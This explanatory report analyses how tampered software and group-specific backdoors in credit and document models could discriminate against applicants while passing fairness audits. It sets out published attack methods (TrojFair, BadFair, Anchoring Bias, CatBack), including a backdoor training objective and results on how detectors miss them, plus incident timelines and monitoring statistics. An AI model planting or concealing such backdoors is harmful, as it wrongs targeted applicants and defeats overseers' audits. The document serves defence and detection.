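Suppose the scoring model adds one point for each month an applicant has lived at the current address. The number of months is missing for 10% of applicants in group A and 50% in group B, perhaps because more people in B rent informally and have no lease to upload. The lender's program normally fills in 36 months when the number is missing, but a tampered library fills in 0, so each of these applicants loses 36 points. Assume that the lender normally approves 60% of them, the same share as for everyone else, and that half of those approved score fewer than 36 points above the cut-off.

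**Fall in approval rate** = share with an empty field × normal approval rate × share of approvals close to the cut-off

For group A this is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 percentage points, and for group B it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15 points.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants a day | 800 | 200 |
| With an empty field | 80 | 100 |
| Normal approvals | 480 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Approvals lost | 24 | 30 |
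| Approvals after the change | 456 (57%) | 90 (45%) |

The adverse impact ratio falls from 1 to 45 ÷ 57 = 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, although the code never refers to anyone's group. Total approvals fall from 600 to 546 a day, which the lender might notice first. The attacker could hide that fall by lowering the cut-off slightly for everyone. Most of the regained approvals would probably go to group A, which has four times as many applicants.

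To detect the tampering, the lender would have to send the same applications with empty fields through the live service and a separate copy built from software versions it trusts, then look for applicants whose two scores differ. As with a tampered gateway, testing the scoring model by itself would reveal nothing, and neither would testing the whole service with only complete applications.

A malicious library might detect such a test and behave normally. Researchers have begun to study interference with audits, though not this exact case. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026), an adversary tried to corrupt an auditor's queries to hide a model's bias. On a model that predicts reoffending, the average error of the paper's auditing method rose only from 0.019 to 0.021, and the error was similarly stable on a German credit model. The adversary hid the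 bias from a competing method in one run out of five.

If the two copies give different scores, the lender still cannot assume an attack. A developer who changed the default from 36 to 0 by mistake would cause the same difference, and only the code and its history could show who made the change.

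## Models that discriminate only when a hidden trigger is present

A backdoor acts only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark on an image. Approval rates therefore do not reveal it, though they can reveal poisoned loan records. Researchers have built backdoors that harm only one group of people, but most of their tests use photographs, medical images and online comments, not loan applications.

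### From an ordinary backdoor to a selective one

Suppose the invented lender adds a downloaded model that sorts payslips into "genuine" and "suspect". To plant an ordinary backdoor, an attacker adds a small grey square to some of the training payslips and labels those payslips "suspect". The trained model sorts other payslips correctly but labels every payslip with the square "suspect", whichever group the applicant belongs to.

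An attacker who wants to harm only one group might add the square and the false label only to that group's payslips. In *TrojFair*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) tried the equivalent on a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, but limiting the trigger to one group hardly made a difference. Every training picture with the trigger had the same label, so the model could ignore the person's sex.

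The attack became selective when the researchers also added the trigger to photographs of men and kept their correct labels. The trigger alone no longer predicted the answer, so the model had to combine it with visible signs of the person's sex. Finally, the researchers adjusted the trigger's pixels on a stand-in model until it worked better on women and worse on men. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) used the same steps on a model that detects toxic comments, with a few added words as the trigger.

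The table shows how often a trigger produced the attacker's answer, first for the target group and then for everyone else.

| Training method | Faces: women / men | Comments: Jewish topics / others |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and false label for everyone | 99.9% / 99.7% | 98.1% / 97.9% |
| Trigger and false label for the target group only | 99.6% / 98.9% | 97.6% / 97.4% |
| Also the trigger with correct labels for the others | 90.4% / 35.3% | 79.5% / 24.4% |
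| Also an optimised trigger | 97.1% / 22.1% | 91.1% / 21.8% |

### The training objective

Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, express the goal of a group-specific backdoor as a single formula. In slightly simpler notation, the attacker looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

**L(θ)** = E_all[−log P_θ(y | x)] + E_other[−log P_θ(y | τ(x))] + E_target[−log P_θ(y* | τ(x))]

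- x is an input, such as a payslip, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added.
- y is the correct answer, and y* is the answer the attacker wants.
- P_θ(y | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to answer y for input x.
- E is an average over training examples: E_all covers everyone, E_target the group under attack, and E_other everyone outside it.

The penalty −log P is zero when the model gives the wanted answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls, from 0.05 at 95% to 3.00 at 5%. The first term trains the model to answer correctly on clean inputs. When the trigger is present, the second term trains it to answer correctly for groups other than the target, and the third trains it to give the attacker's answer for the target group.

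Take genuine payslips, for which the attacker wants the answer "suspect". An honest model that always gives "genuine" 95% has penalties of 0.05, 0.05 and 3.00, or 3.10 in total. An ordinary backdoor, which rejects everyone's payslip once the square appears, has penalties of 0.05, 3.00 and 0.05, which is also 3.10. A model that checks for both the square and the group can bring all three penalties down to 0.05, a total of 0.15. Training therefore pushes the model towards this behaviour:

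| Genuine payslip from | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | "Genuine" | "Genuine" |
| Group B | "Genuine" | "Suspect" |

The model can discriminate without a field that names the applicant's group. In the experiments, it inferred the group from the content, such as a face or the subject of a comment. On a payslip, it could infer the group from a name or an address.

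### The experiments of 2023 and 2024

The next table gives results for six tasks. The first three come from TrojFair and use ResNet-18, a small image model. The other three come from BadFair and use Llama-3-8B, a language model Meta released in 2024. "Success" is the share of triggered inputs that the model put in the attacker's target class.

| Task | Target group | Attacker's answer | Success, target group | Success, others | Clean accuracy before → after |
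|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age from faces | Women | Age 0–9 | 97.1% | 22.1% | 71.7% → 71.6% |
| Skin disease (Fitzpatrick17k data) | Dark-skinned patients | Malignant | 93.6% | 12.4% | 80.4% → 79.9% |
| Skin disease (ISIC data) | Patients under 20 | A type of skin cancer | 88.9% | 4.3% | 86.8% → 86.4% |
| Toxic comments | Jewish topics | Not toxic | 95.6% | 22.0% | 91.5% → 91.2% |
| Tone of tweets | Women | Negative | 84.1% | 24.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
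| Subject of news items | Asia | Sports | 95.3% | 9.2% | 90.7% → 90.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.4 percentage points in these six cases, a drop that a user could easily miss. The attacks were less precise than they appear in the four-cell table, because the trigger also worked on about a fifth of the men and a quarter of the tweets outside the target group. In the comment and news tasks, the "group" is the subject of the text rather than the person affected by the decision, so those results are less relevant to a lender.

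In the face experiment, the researchers put the trigger on 15% of the training data. When they used only 1%, the attack still worked on 87.6% of women, but it also worked on 40.9% of men. Poisoning less data reduced the attack's selectivity more than its effectiveness.

The attacker in both papers can change training data but cannot see the victim's model. Xue and colleagues optimised a trigger on one language model, DeBERTa, and used it to poison another, RoBERTa. The trigger succeeded on 86.6% of comments about Jewish topics and 23.6% of other comments, not far from the 91.1% and 21.8% they got when they used RoBERTa for both steps.

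An earlier attack, Un-Fair Trojan, targets models trained jointly through federated learning. Furth, Khreishah and colleagues (2025) report in *Unfair Trojan* that it can worsen demographic parity by up to 30% without a significant loss of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues say that a 2022 version of this work requires a more powerful attacker than theirs does, because the attacker has access to a participant's model and can replace the shared one. They add that its effect on unfairness by age in image recognition stayed below 27%.

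### Why a fairness audit passes the model

An audit on clean data tests the model only without the trigger, when it treats both groups correctly. In the face experiment, accuracy on clean data differed between men and women by 0.96 percentage points in the model without a backdoor and 0.99 in the backdoored one. With the trigger present, the difference was 49.6 points. An auditor could find this gap only by including the trigger in the test, but does not know what the trigger is.

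An audit can also find a disparity unrelated to the backdoor. On the ISIC skin images, the gap between age groups was 13.1 points for the clean model and 13.7 for the backdoored one. A careful auditor would object to both models, but the gaps would not help identify which had the backdoor.

Monitoring live decisions may not help much if the trigger is rare. If it appeared in 10 of group B's 200 daily applications and made the model reject 6 people it would otherwise have approved, the group's approvals would fall from 120 to 114. The adverse impact ratio would be 0.95, well above the usual warning threshold of 0.8.

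### Why the usual detectors struggled

Many backdoor detectors try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, Neural Cleanse, a detector for image models, searches for the smallest change to the input that makes the model give that answer for all kinds of input. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the rest, the detector reports a backdoor. This works when a trigger affects everyone. A group-specific trigger fails on most inputs in a mixed sample, so the search may find no small change that works for all of them.

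Xue and colleagues measured the effect with PICCOLO and DBS, two detectors for language models. They trained 50 clean models and 50 backdoored ones for each type of attack, then counted how many backdoored models each detector caught.

| Attack | PICCOLO | DBS |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLE (ordinary backdoor, added words) | 49 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Syntactic (ordinary backdoor, sentence structure) | 45 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
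| BadFair (group-specific) | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

The detectors missed most of the backdoors in the BadFair test, though they flagged only one or two clean models.

Zheng and colleagues changed Neural Cleanse to search for a trigger separately within each group, but it did little or no better than chance at telling backdoored models from clean ones. They tested it on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each dataset. On the face data, it flagged six of each. Its accuracy was 60% on one skin dataset and 50% on the other.

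A similar change to PICCOLO classified 14 of 20 models correctly. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. Both methods assume that the defender knows which characteristic the attacker chose, such as religion or gender, so a lender that searched by gender could miss a backdoor aimed at an ethnic group.

In all these tests, the people who designed the attack also ran the defence, and they had little reason to tune the defence as carefully as the attack. A specialist in detection might get better results.

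### A backdoor that survives further training

Companies often train a downloaded model further on their own data, which tends to weaken a backdoor by overwriting part of what the model learned before. Luo and Shu looked for a group-specific backdoor that would better survive this training. They used models that read images and text together, the kind a lender might choose for scanned payslips. In their scenario, the attacker trains a model and publishes it on a hub. The attacker can guess what field the model's users work in, but cannot see their data or choose their training method.

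They added two techniques to the objective above. The first changes the model's internal representation of an input, which is the list of numbers the model calculates before it answers. Extra penalties keep the representations of the other group's triggered images close to those of their clean versions. For the target group, the penalties move the triggered images' representations away from the clean ones and into a tight cluster. Later training tends to shift this cluster as a whole instead of scattering it.

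The second technique simulates the further training that a later user might do. The attacker trains the poisoned model on clean data from similar tasks, then adjusts the trigger until it works on the changed model. After repeating these steps several times, the attacker plants the backdoor again with the improved trigger.

The main test used HAM10000, a collection of skin images. The attack was meant to make the model answer "melanoma" for women when the trigger was present. The table gives the accuracy of LLaVA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on images with the trigger.

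| Attack | At release: women / men | After one further round | After two further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| New attack | 11.3% / 60.5% | 60.6% / 90.7% | 62.3% / 93.2% |
| TrojFair | 10.1% / 74.4% | 70.5% / 86.7% | 84.4% / 93.2% |
| BadFair | 12.5% / 68.1% | 78.9% / 88.4% | 86.1% / 92.5% |

After two rounds, the new attack still left a 31-point gap, compared with 9 and 6 points for the older attacks. But it too had become much weaker, since accuracy for women rose from 11% to 62%. On chest X-rays, where the attack targeted men, the gap shrank from 23 points to 14.

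The new attack was also less well hidden at release than after further training. On clean skin images, the released model was 8.4 points more accurate for women than for men, and this gap fell to between 0.6 and 1.5 points after two further rounds. An auditor who tested the model on the day of download might have noticed the gap, but it would not have exposed the backdoor, because it favoured women, the group under attack, and the two older attacks left gaps of about the same size.

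A common way to stop a model from forgetting is to mix old training examples into each new round. Luo and Shu found that this strengthened the backdoor, which the model had also learned earlier. They report a gap of 71 points with this method and 58 to 69 points with the others. However, their main results show a gap of only 28 to 33 points for those other methods on the same model and data, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

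The backdoor's strength also depends on the data. When the researchers tried the trigger on skin images from a different group of patients, LLaVA's gap never exceeded 7 points. The backdoor would probably be weaker at a lender whose documents differ a lot from those used to develop the attack.

Luo and Shu tested two defences that do not require knowing the trigger. Spectral Signatures finds training examples whose internal representations stand out and removes them. With this defence, the gap still grew from 7.7 points at release to 16.1 after two further rounds. Fine-pruning removes some of a network's neurons, its small calculating units, and retrains the rest. Pruning 30% of them reduced the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points. This was the best result of any defence tried against this attack, but it did not remove the backdoor.

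### Backdoors in tables of data

A credit-scoring model usually takes a table as input, with one row for each applicant and columns such as income and debts. Many lenders train the model themselves, often as a large set of decision trees, without downloading any weights. *CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2026) shows that such a model can still acquire a backdoor through its training data.

Tables are awkward for an attacker because they mix numbers with categories such as "employed" or "student", and nobody can increase "student" by 5%. The researchers first turn each category into a number according to how often it occurs:

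**r** = (c_max − c) ÷ (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of times the category occurs, and c_max is the count for the most common category in that column. If "employed" occurs 601 times and "student" 301 times, "employed" becomes 0 and "student" becomes 300 ÷ 600 = 0.5. A small offset separates categories with equal counts.

The attacker then trains a stand-in model and searches for a single set of column changes that pushes records towards the attacker's chosen answer while keeping their values common. The attacker applies these changes to a small share of the records, labels those records with the chosen answer, and converts the numbers back into categories. A model trained on this table learns to give that answer for any record with the same changes.

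The researchers tested five datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost, a widely used tree model. The search does not work directly on trees, so they designed the trigger on a neural network and used it against XGBoost. When 1% of the training records were changed, the attack succeeded on about 99% of triggered records in census income data and about 94% in data from a bank's marketing campaign. Accuracy on clean records stayed within about one percentage point of that of a model trained on unaltered data. The attack also succeeded at least 97% of the time on models that Google's AutoML service trained from the poisoned tables, and the service gave no warning.

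The invented lender trains on 100,000 records, so a trigger attack that poisons 1% of them needs 1,000 poisoned loans, or one in 20 of those the lender buys. Poisoning without a trigger would take about 9,100, at the low end of the published experiments. The main experiments assume that the attacker sees the whole training set, but the attack still worked fairly well when the attacker had only a tenth of it, with success rates against XGBoost of 95% on the census data and 83% on the bank data.

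Searching the table for unusual records did not help. In the census data, Isolation Forest, a common method, flagged 520 clean records and missed all 520 poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in a network's internal calculations, did not detect the backdoors in the neural networks. Fine-pruning almost eliminated the backdoor from one card-fraud model, but another model, tested on the bank data, still gave the attacker's answer in nearly every case after pruning. These tests do not show how to detect a backdoor in a tree model, which has no neurons to examine or remove.

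CatBack's trigger is not specific to a group, and none of its five datasets records lending decisions. Tajalli and colleagues mention an older attack on loan data, but a simple range check would catch it because it set six columns to values above any in the real records.

A group-specific version of the attack seems possible for decision trees. A tree tests one column after another, so it could check for the trigger and then for a postcode where most residents belong to group B. The attacker would also have to supply records from other groups that have the trigger and the correct label, as in TrojFair. It is not known whether this would work with 1,000 bought loans.

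### What an attacker would need at a lender

In the experiments, the researchers added the trigger to the test inputs. At a lender, an attacker would need a way to get the trigger into the applications of the people they want to harm, who have no reason to include it. This is probably the largest obstacle to using such a backdoor against real applicants.

The attacker could use a trigger that already appears in many documents, such as the layout of one payroll program. But then the attacker could not control when the backdoor acts, and the lender's test documents might contain the trigger by chance. Natural-looking triggers may also be less selective. When Xue and colleagues used a sentence structure as the trigger instead of added words, the attack's success rate fell from 91.1% to 79.3% on the target group and rose from 21.8% to 32.2% on the others.

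A tampered gateway library could add the trigger to documents on their way to the model, but anyone who controls the gateway can also change the income on a payslip directly. The backdoor would mainly help conceal the attack, because a stray mark looks more innocent than a changed number. The attack in *Anchoring Bias* would need this kind of access, because half of its trigger is text added to the question, and the lender's own code writes the question.

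TrojFair, BadFair and *Anchoring Bias* all test models that choose one answer from a short list. The lender's document reader instead writes out an income, a rent and a list of debts, and both Xue and colleagues and Luo and Shu acknowledge that their results may not apply to models that generate text. The published evidence therefore applies best to a downloaded model that sorts documents or assigns a risk label. It is weaker for the document reader. For the lender's own scoring model, it supports the possibility of a backdoor, but not yet of one that singles out a group.

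### Who might want such an effect

Papers on these attacks suggest several motives. Liang, Cheng and colleagues, in *FABLE*, imagine a social media company that hires a spy to take a job at a competitor. The spy poisons the competitor's model for detecting abusive posts so that it mistreats one group, and the competitor loses its users' trust. Zheng and colleagues suggest that attackers may want to make money or create chaos, and Xue and colleagues add that they may want to manipulate public opinion.

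A group-specific backdoor best suits an attacker who wants to discredit a firm. A rival, or an employee with a grievance, could wait until the lender had passed its audits and then submit pairs of applications that all contained the trigger and differed only in the applicant's group. The refusals would look like proof of discrimination. The attacker could easily place the trigger because they would write the applications themselves. The lender could defend itself only by finding the trigger and showing that ordinary applicants got equal treatment.

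A saboteur aims to damage the lender's business, for example by driving good borrowers to a competitor. A backdoor would have to act often to do much damage, and it would then show up in the approval rates. Bias without a trigger, or a general loss of accuracy, would be easier to produce.

**Fraud** needs the opposite effect, which is approval of particular applications. A criminal can put the trigger in those applications, so an ordinary backdoor that makes the model approve them is enough. Making the backdoor depend on the applicant's group would only limit who could use it. Fraud is the most practical use of a backdoor in lending, and CatBack's results are closer to it than to discrimination.

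Someone who only wanted to harm group B would have little use for a trigger, except to get past audits, because poisoned records or altered code would affect every applicant in the group without one.

### The public record

TrojFair, BadFair and FABLE use hypothetical attackers to illustrate deliberately biased decisions. Real attackers have compromised LiteLLM, Trivy, Ultralytics and torchtriton, but investigators reported stolen credentials, stolen files and cryptocurrency mining, not altered decisions about people.

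Someone may still have biased a credit decision through a tampered component. The experimental papers are not surveys of incident databases or regulators' cases, where a real example would be most likely to appear. An investigator might also have recorded such a case as ordinary discrimination. An applicant sees only a refusal, and a lender that finds a gap between groups will usually suspect its data or its own model before an attacker.

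## How long an attack lasts, and how to find the people affected

To identify the people harmed by a tampered component, a lender needs to know when the harm began and ended. News reports usually give only the length of time that a malicious version was available on a registry. The attack can last much longer, because withdrawing the package does not cancel stolen keys or remove copies that companies have already installed.

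### Five times to establish

The table uses the October release of LiteLLM as an example. The release time is real, and the lender's times are invented.

| Time | What happens | At the lender (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The attacker publishes the malicious version | Wednesday, 11:39 |
| Installation | An automatic rebuild fetches it | Wednesday, 12:30 |
| First harm | Python starts, and the malware sends out the lender's keys | Wednesday, 12:31 |
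| Detection | An engineer reads about the attack and checks the servers | Thursday, 09:00 |
| End of harm | The lender has rebuilt the servers and cancelled the last stolen key | Thursday, 15:00 |

The attack window runs from the start of the first harm to the end of the last, which here is about 26 and a half hours, although PyPI offered the package for less than two. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the attacker took nothing with the keys. Nobody can recall customer records after an attacker copies them. SOCRadar found a broker on Telegram offering more than 150 GB of compressed data from the campaign that included the March attack on LiteLLM.

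Companies also detect the same attack at different times. Several security firms spotted the October release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid, so the lender in the table installed malware that specialists had known about for three-quarters of an hour.

The gaps can be much longer when an attack alters decisions. A model with a backdoor may run for months before it receives a document containing the trigger, so the first harm can come long after installation. If the lender wrongly refused an applicant, deleting the model doesn't end the harm, which continues at least until somebody corrects the decision.

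What a withdrawal achieves depends on the kind of component:

| Component | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Software library | New installations from the registry | Installed copies, backdoors and the use of stolen keys |
| Downloaded model or adapter | New downloads from the hub | Copies on companies' servers, and models trained further from them |
| Dataset | New purchases | The effect on every model already trained on it |
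| Hosted model service | Harmful answers to all customers, once the provider restores a clean version | The use of copied data, and decisions already made |

### The disputed length of the March attack

LiteLLM reported that the malicious March versions were on PyPI for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, but it told users to check anything they had installed between 10:39 and 16:00. Dholakia and Jaff explain that the window ends at 16:00 because LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by then. PyPI had quarantined them earlier, which blocks downloads but keeps the files. The advice therefore covers the whole time the files existed, with a margin for error.

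The margin was necessary because 40 minutes is probably too short. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives a similar 46 minutes, with the quarantine at 11:25. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, which puts the quarantine at 13:11, or at 13:24 if PyPI counted from the upload of the second malicious version at 10:52. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, and Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says the versions were available for at least two hours. Willison (2026) wrote of "just a few hours" in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, published on the day of the attack.

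PyPI's figure is the most credible, since PyPI carried out the quarantine. The shorter accounts also conflict with the timing of the first report, which PyPI received 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so no earlier than 11:58. A quarantine at 11:25 would have come half an hour before that report. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the first report came from FutureSearch itself, and Integrity360 dates FutureSearch's discovery of the malware to 11:48.

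The download counts also fit the longer window. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, while PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole attack, so FutureSearch seems to have measured only the beginning.

A company that rebuilt its software at 12:30 that day was safe by LiteLLM's figure but could have installed the malware by PyPI's. LiteLLM published two scripts, written by a user, that search a company's build records for the malicious versions. Their preset search period ends at 12:44, so unless somebody changed the setting, they would miss installations in about the last half-hour before the quarantine.

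The malicious version could still be installed after 16:00. Installer programs keep local copies of what they download, so a rebuild the next day could install it again without contacting PyPI. FutureSearch and Integrity360 both told users to delete these copies.

### October and other measured windows

The October times are less disputed. Help Net Security reports that the malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Vanguard USA, citing Wiz, puts the PyPI quarantine three minutes earlier, at 13:20. Help Net Security also reports that the container images were available from 11:46 to 14:20. According to IT-Administrator, the affected tags on GitHub's container registry stopped working at about 13:51.

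According to The Hacker News, the first report in LiteLLM's timeline came at 12:06 from a researcher at the security firm Upwind. PyPI kept serving the package for 77 minutes after that report, and about an hour and a half after the first security firms noticed it.

| Malicious release | Available for | Later effects |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, a build tool on npm, August 2025 | 5 h 20 min | Attackers used stolen tokens to make private code public |
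| Two Trivy container images, 22–23 March 2026 | 9 h 57 min | Stolen data from the campaign went on sale |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, 24 March 2026 | 2 h 32 min | The last known capture of data came almost seven hours after the quarantine |
| LiteLLM on PyPI, 21 October 2026 | 1 h 44 min | The attacker tested stolen Amazon keys about four and a half hours after taking them |
| LiteLLM container images, 21 October 2026 | 2 h 34 min | As above |

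The Nx figures come from Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware*, and the Trivy times from SOCRadar. SOCRadar also puts the last data capture of the March campaign at 20:09 UTC, about nine hours after the quarantine. It gets nine hours because it accepts the 40-minute account; measured from PyPI's time, the gap is just under seven hours. Either way, the malware kept collecting data on infected machines after the registry had blocked it.

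All these releases stole credentials, and users or security firms noticed them within hours. Nobody has published a comparable measurement of how long a component that alters decisions goes unnoticed, and there is little reason to expect the time to be as short. The March malware was discovered because it crashed computers, which a model that refuses a few more loans would not do.

### Sixteen refusals a day

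Suppose the lender's platform has a backdoor that affects group B but not group A, and that something ordinary triggers it, such as the layout of one payroll program. The trigger is present in 15% of group B's applications and causes the platform to refuse 90% of those that it would otherwise approve. Without the backdoor, these applicants would have the same 60% approval rate as everyone else.

1. Group B sends 200 applications a day, of which 15%, or 30, contain the trigger.
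2. The lender would normally approve 60% of those 30, or 18.
3. The backdoor turns 90% of the 18 into refusals, which is 16.2 people a day.
4. Group B's approvals fall from 120 to 103.8, a rate of 51.9%.
5. The adverse impact ratio is 51.9 ÷ 60 = 0.865.

The ratio passes the four-fifths rule, although the lender wrongly refuses about 16 people a day, or 227 in 14 days. Total approvals fall from 600 to about 584 a day. Chance alone moves that total by about 15 on a typical day, so nobody is likely to notice the drop.

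A statistical test is more sensitive than the fixed threshold of 0.8. The two-proportion test divides the gap between the approval rates by the amount that chance would typically produce:

**z** = (p_A − p_B) ÷ √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B]

Here p is a group's approval rate and n is its number of applicants. After one day:

z = 0.081 ÷ √(0.6 × 0.4/800 + 0.519 × 0.481/200) = 0.081 ÷ 0.0393 = 2.06

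As the lender collects more days of data, the gap stays the same but the chance variation shrinks, so the expected z grows with the square root of the number of days. It reaches 3 after just over two days. The z that the lender actually calculates will usually be within about 1 of the expected value, so an alarm set at 3 has only an even chance of going off after two days.

| Days of data | People wrongly refused | Expected z | Chance that z exceeds 3 |
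|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.06 | 17% |
| 2 | 32 | 2.91 | 46% |
| 3 | 49 | 3.57 | 71% |
| 5 | 81 | 4.60 | 95% |
| 14 | 227 | 7.70 | Almost 100% |

### False alarms and ordinary changes

Statisticians often treat a z beyond 1.96 in either direction as significant, because chance produces one only 5% of the time. But if nothing is wrong, a lender that runs 14 independent daily tests still has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of at least one false alarm. A threshold of about 2.9 reduces that to 5%, so an alarm at 3 is reasonable for two weeks of monitoring. Over a year, an alarm at 3 would still produce about one false alarm, and more if the lender also compares men with women or young with old.

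The formula assumes that applicants are independent and that the two groups' true approval rates are equal and constant, but real rates change. If an advertising campaign attracts people with higher debts, and more of them come from group B, the gap widens without any attack. Suppose such changes typically shift the gap by 3 percentage points from one day to the next. The expected z after one day then drops to 1.64, and it takes between three and four days to reach 3. If the campaign lasts a month, the shift does not average out, so with more days of data the expected z rises towards 0.081 ÷ 0.03 = 2.7 but never reaches 3.

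Many lenders will also have a gap between groups' approval rates before any attack. If the lender normally approved 55% of group B, a test against group A's 60% would flag a problem before any tampering. It is more useful to compare the present gap with the usual one, adjusted for income, debts and loan size.

The lender could find the backdoor much faster if it compared applications by the right feature. In group B, the approval rate is 6% for applicants with the trigger and 60% for the rest, a difference that gives a z-score above 9 in a single day. The lender doesn't know the trigger, but it can compare refusal rates across every feature it records, including the software that produced each payslip. Testing thousands of features at a threshold of 3 produces dozens of false alarms, though few would come near 9. The search fails if the trigger is a pattern of pixels that the lender doesn't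 record as a feature.

### When the lender may not record race or ethnicity

All these calculations require knowing who belongs to group B. In the United States, Regulation B, a federal rule on equal access to credit, generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about race or ethnicity, with exceptions such as home loans. Lenders and researchers therefore often estimate group membership from surnames and addresses. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines the two with population statistics. For two groups it works like this:

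**P(B | surname, area)** = s × b ÷ [s × b + (1 − s) × a]

- s is the share of people with that surname who belong to group B.
- b is the share of all group B's members who live in the applicant's area.
- a is the same share for group A.

If 40% of people with a surname belong to B and the other 60% to A, and the area is home to 0.06% of B and 0.02% of A, the probability that a person with that surname living there belongs to B is 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.012), or two-thirds. The method assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true.

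Errors in the estimate make the gap look smaller. Suppose the method correctly assigns 140 of the 200 applicants from group B to B, but also assigns 40 of the 800 from group A to B. Then 77.8% of the 180 people in the estimated group B really belong to B, as do 7.3% of the 820 people in the estimated group A.

**Measured gap** = true gap × (77.8% − 7.3%) = 8.1 × 0.705 = 5.7 percentage points

The measured adverse impact ratio rises from 0.865 to 0.90. The expected z after one day falls from 2.06 to 1.39, so z takes almost five days instead of two to reach 3. The lender wrongly refuses about 75 people in that time instead of about 34.

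This correction can be wrong if the method's mistakes are related to the lender's decisions, and they may well be. For example, people from B who live mostly among members of A may earn more than others in their group, and the method tends to miss them. If so, the people it does identify are poorer on average than B as a whole, which creates an estimated gap even at a fair lender. Comparing this week's estimated gap with last month's removes most of that error, provided the error stays constant.

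A backdoor that infers an applicant's group from names and addresses would make some of the same mistakes as the estimate. It would harm applicants from A whose names and addresses suggest that they belong to B, and spare members of B whose names and addresses do not. The estimate would therefore measure the harm to the people the backdoor targets quite accurately, even though it puts some of them in the wrong group.

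The lender can also test for this without estimating anyone's group. It can take real applications it refused, replace the name and address with ones typical of group A, and run them through the platform again. Because the documents are real, they still contain whatever trigger caused the refusal, unless editing destroys it, in which case the test fails. An unusual number of reversals would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, though some could have an innocent cause if the scoring model uses the address.

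### Which version handled each decision

Once the lender suspects a component, its engineers should disconnect the affected machines and copy their disks before deleting the component and restarting, because a clean reinstallation would destroy evidence. In OSV (2026), a public vulnerability database, the advisory on the March release recommends isolating the environment and reviewing it for unexpected changes and network traffic. LiteLLM advised keeping relevant files if a security team is investigating.

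| What to preserve | What it can establish |
|---|---|
| Build logs and lists of exact library versions | Which components went into each build |
| Hashes of container images, with start and stop times | Which build was running when |
| Model files, adapters and configuration | Whether the weights changed, and how the model behaves in tests |
| Applicants' original uploads | What the platform should have read |
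| Extracted values, scores, cut-offs and decisions | At which step a value changed |
| Network records and the database's access history | What data left, and which keys the attacker used |

An image's hash is essential because a tag is not a reliable record. If the lender's log for 21 October records only that it started the "latest" image, that tag now points to a different image. The lender would have to use the download time and the registry's history to work out which image it ran. A download from Docker Hub at 14:00 would have been the malicious image, but GitHub's registry had already stopped serving it by then.

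Some of these records should be kept on a system that the platform cannot change, so that an intruder cannot delete them the way the attacker did at LiteLLM in October.

Missing records can also make an affected system look clean. The script that LiteLLM published for GitHub treats a build as having no match when it cannot retrieve the build log, for example because GitHub has deleted it. "No matches found" may therefore mean only that the logs could not be retrieved. IT-Administrator reports LiteLLM's October warning that failing to find the malicious files did not mean a system was clean.

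Companies usually replace software gradually, so two builds may handle applications at the same time for an hour or more. The lender can tell which build made each decision only if the decision was recorded with the identifier of the build and model that produced it. Without that identifier, the lender has to treat everyone who applied during the overlap as possibly affected.

To find the people whose data was stolen, the lender needs to know when the attacker held a working key. The database's access history may show which records somebody read with that key. If the database kept no such history, the lender can only assume that the attacker read everything the key could open.

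### Rescoring and correcting decisions

The lender can find the people wrongly refused by reprocessing the applications with clean components. It should start from the original uploads, because a tampered gateway or document reader may have falsified the stored incomes. It should also apply the lending rules and cut-off in force at the time of each original decision, so that any differences come from the tampering rather than a later policy change.

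Choosing a clean version can be difficult. For a malicious library, the last version before the attack is usually good enough. But if the lender trained its scoring model on falsified records, every model since it bought those records is suspect, and it may have to retrain without them.

Two runs without the backdoor may also give different results, since a language model can read a blurred payslip differently the second time. The lender can measure how often this happens by rescoring applications from before the attack. Suppose the clean version approves 1% of the people whom the lender had properly refused. During the 14 days of the backdoor, the lender refused 5,827 people, 5,600 properly and 227 because of the trigger. Rescoring all of them would produce about 283 approvals, consisting of the 227 victims and 56 people who had been properly refused.

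The lender cannot tell the two apart unless it has found the trigger. The simplest course is to reconsider all 283, which is a small burden compared with leaving a victim out. The lender also does not need to know anyone's race or ethnicity to do this, because it rescores every refusal from both groups.

The lender has to correct the stored decision, contact the applicants it wrongly refused, withdraw any false reasons it gave in its letters, and offer the loan on the terms available when they applied. A person whose income has fallen since then should not lose the loan because of the delay. Some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and they keep losing money until they repay that loan or somebody compensates them. The lender also has to remove the false refusals from any data it uses to train later models.

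Based on the example's figures, about 212 of the 227 applicants would have repaid their loans, so the lender also has a business reason to recover their applications.

### What a supplier's assurance covers

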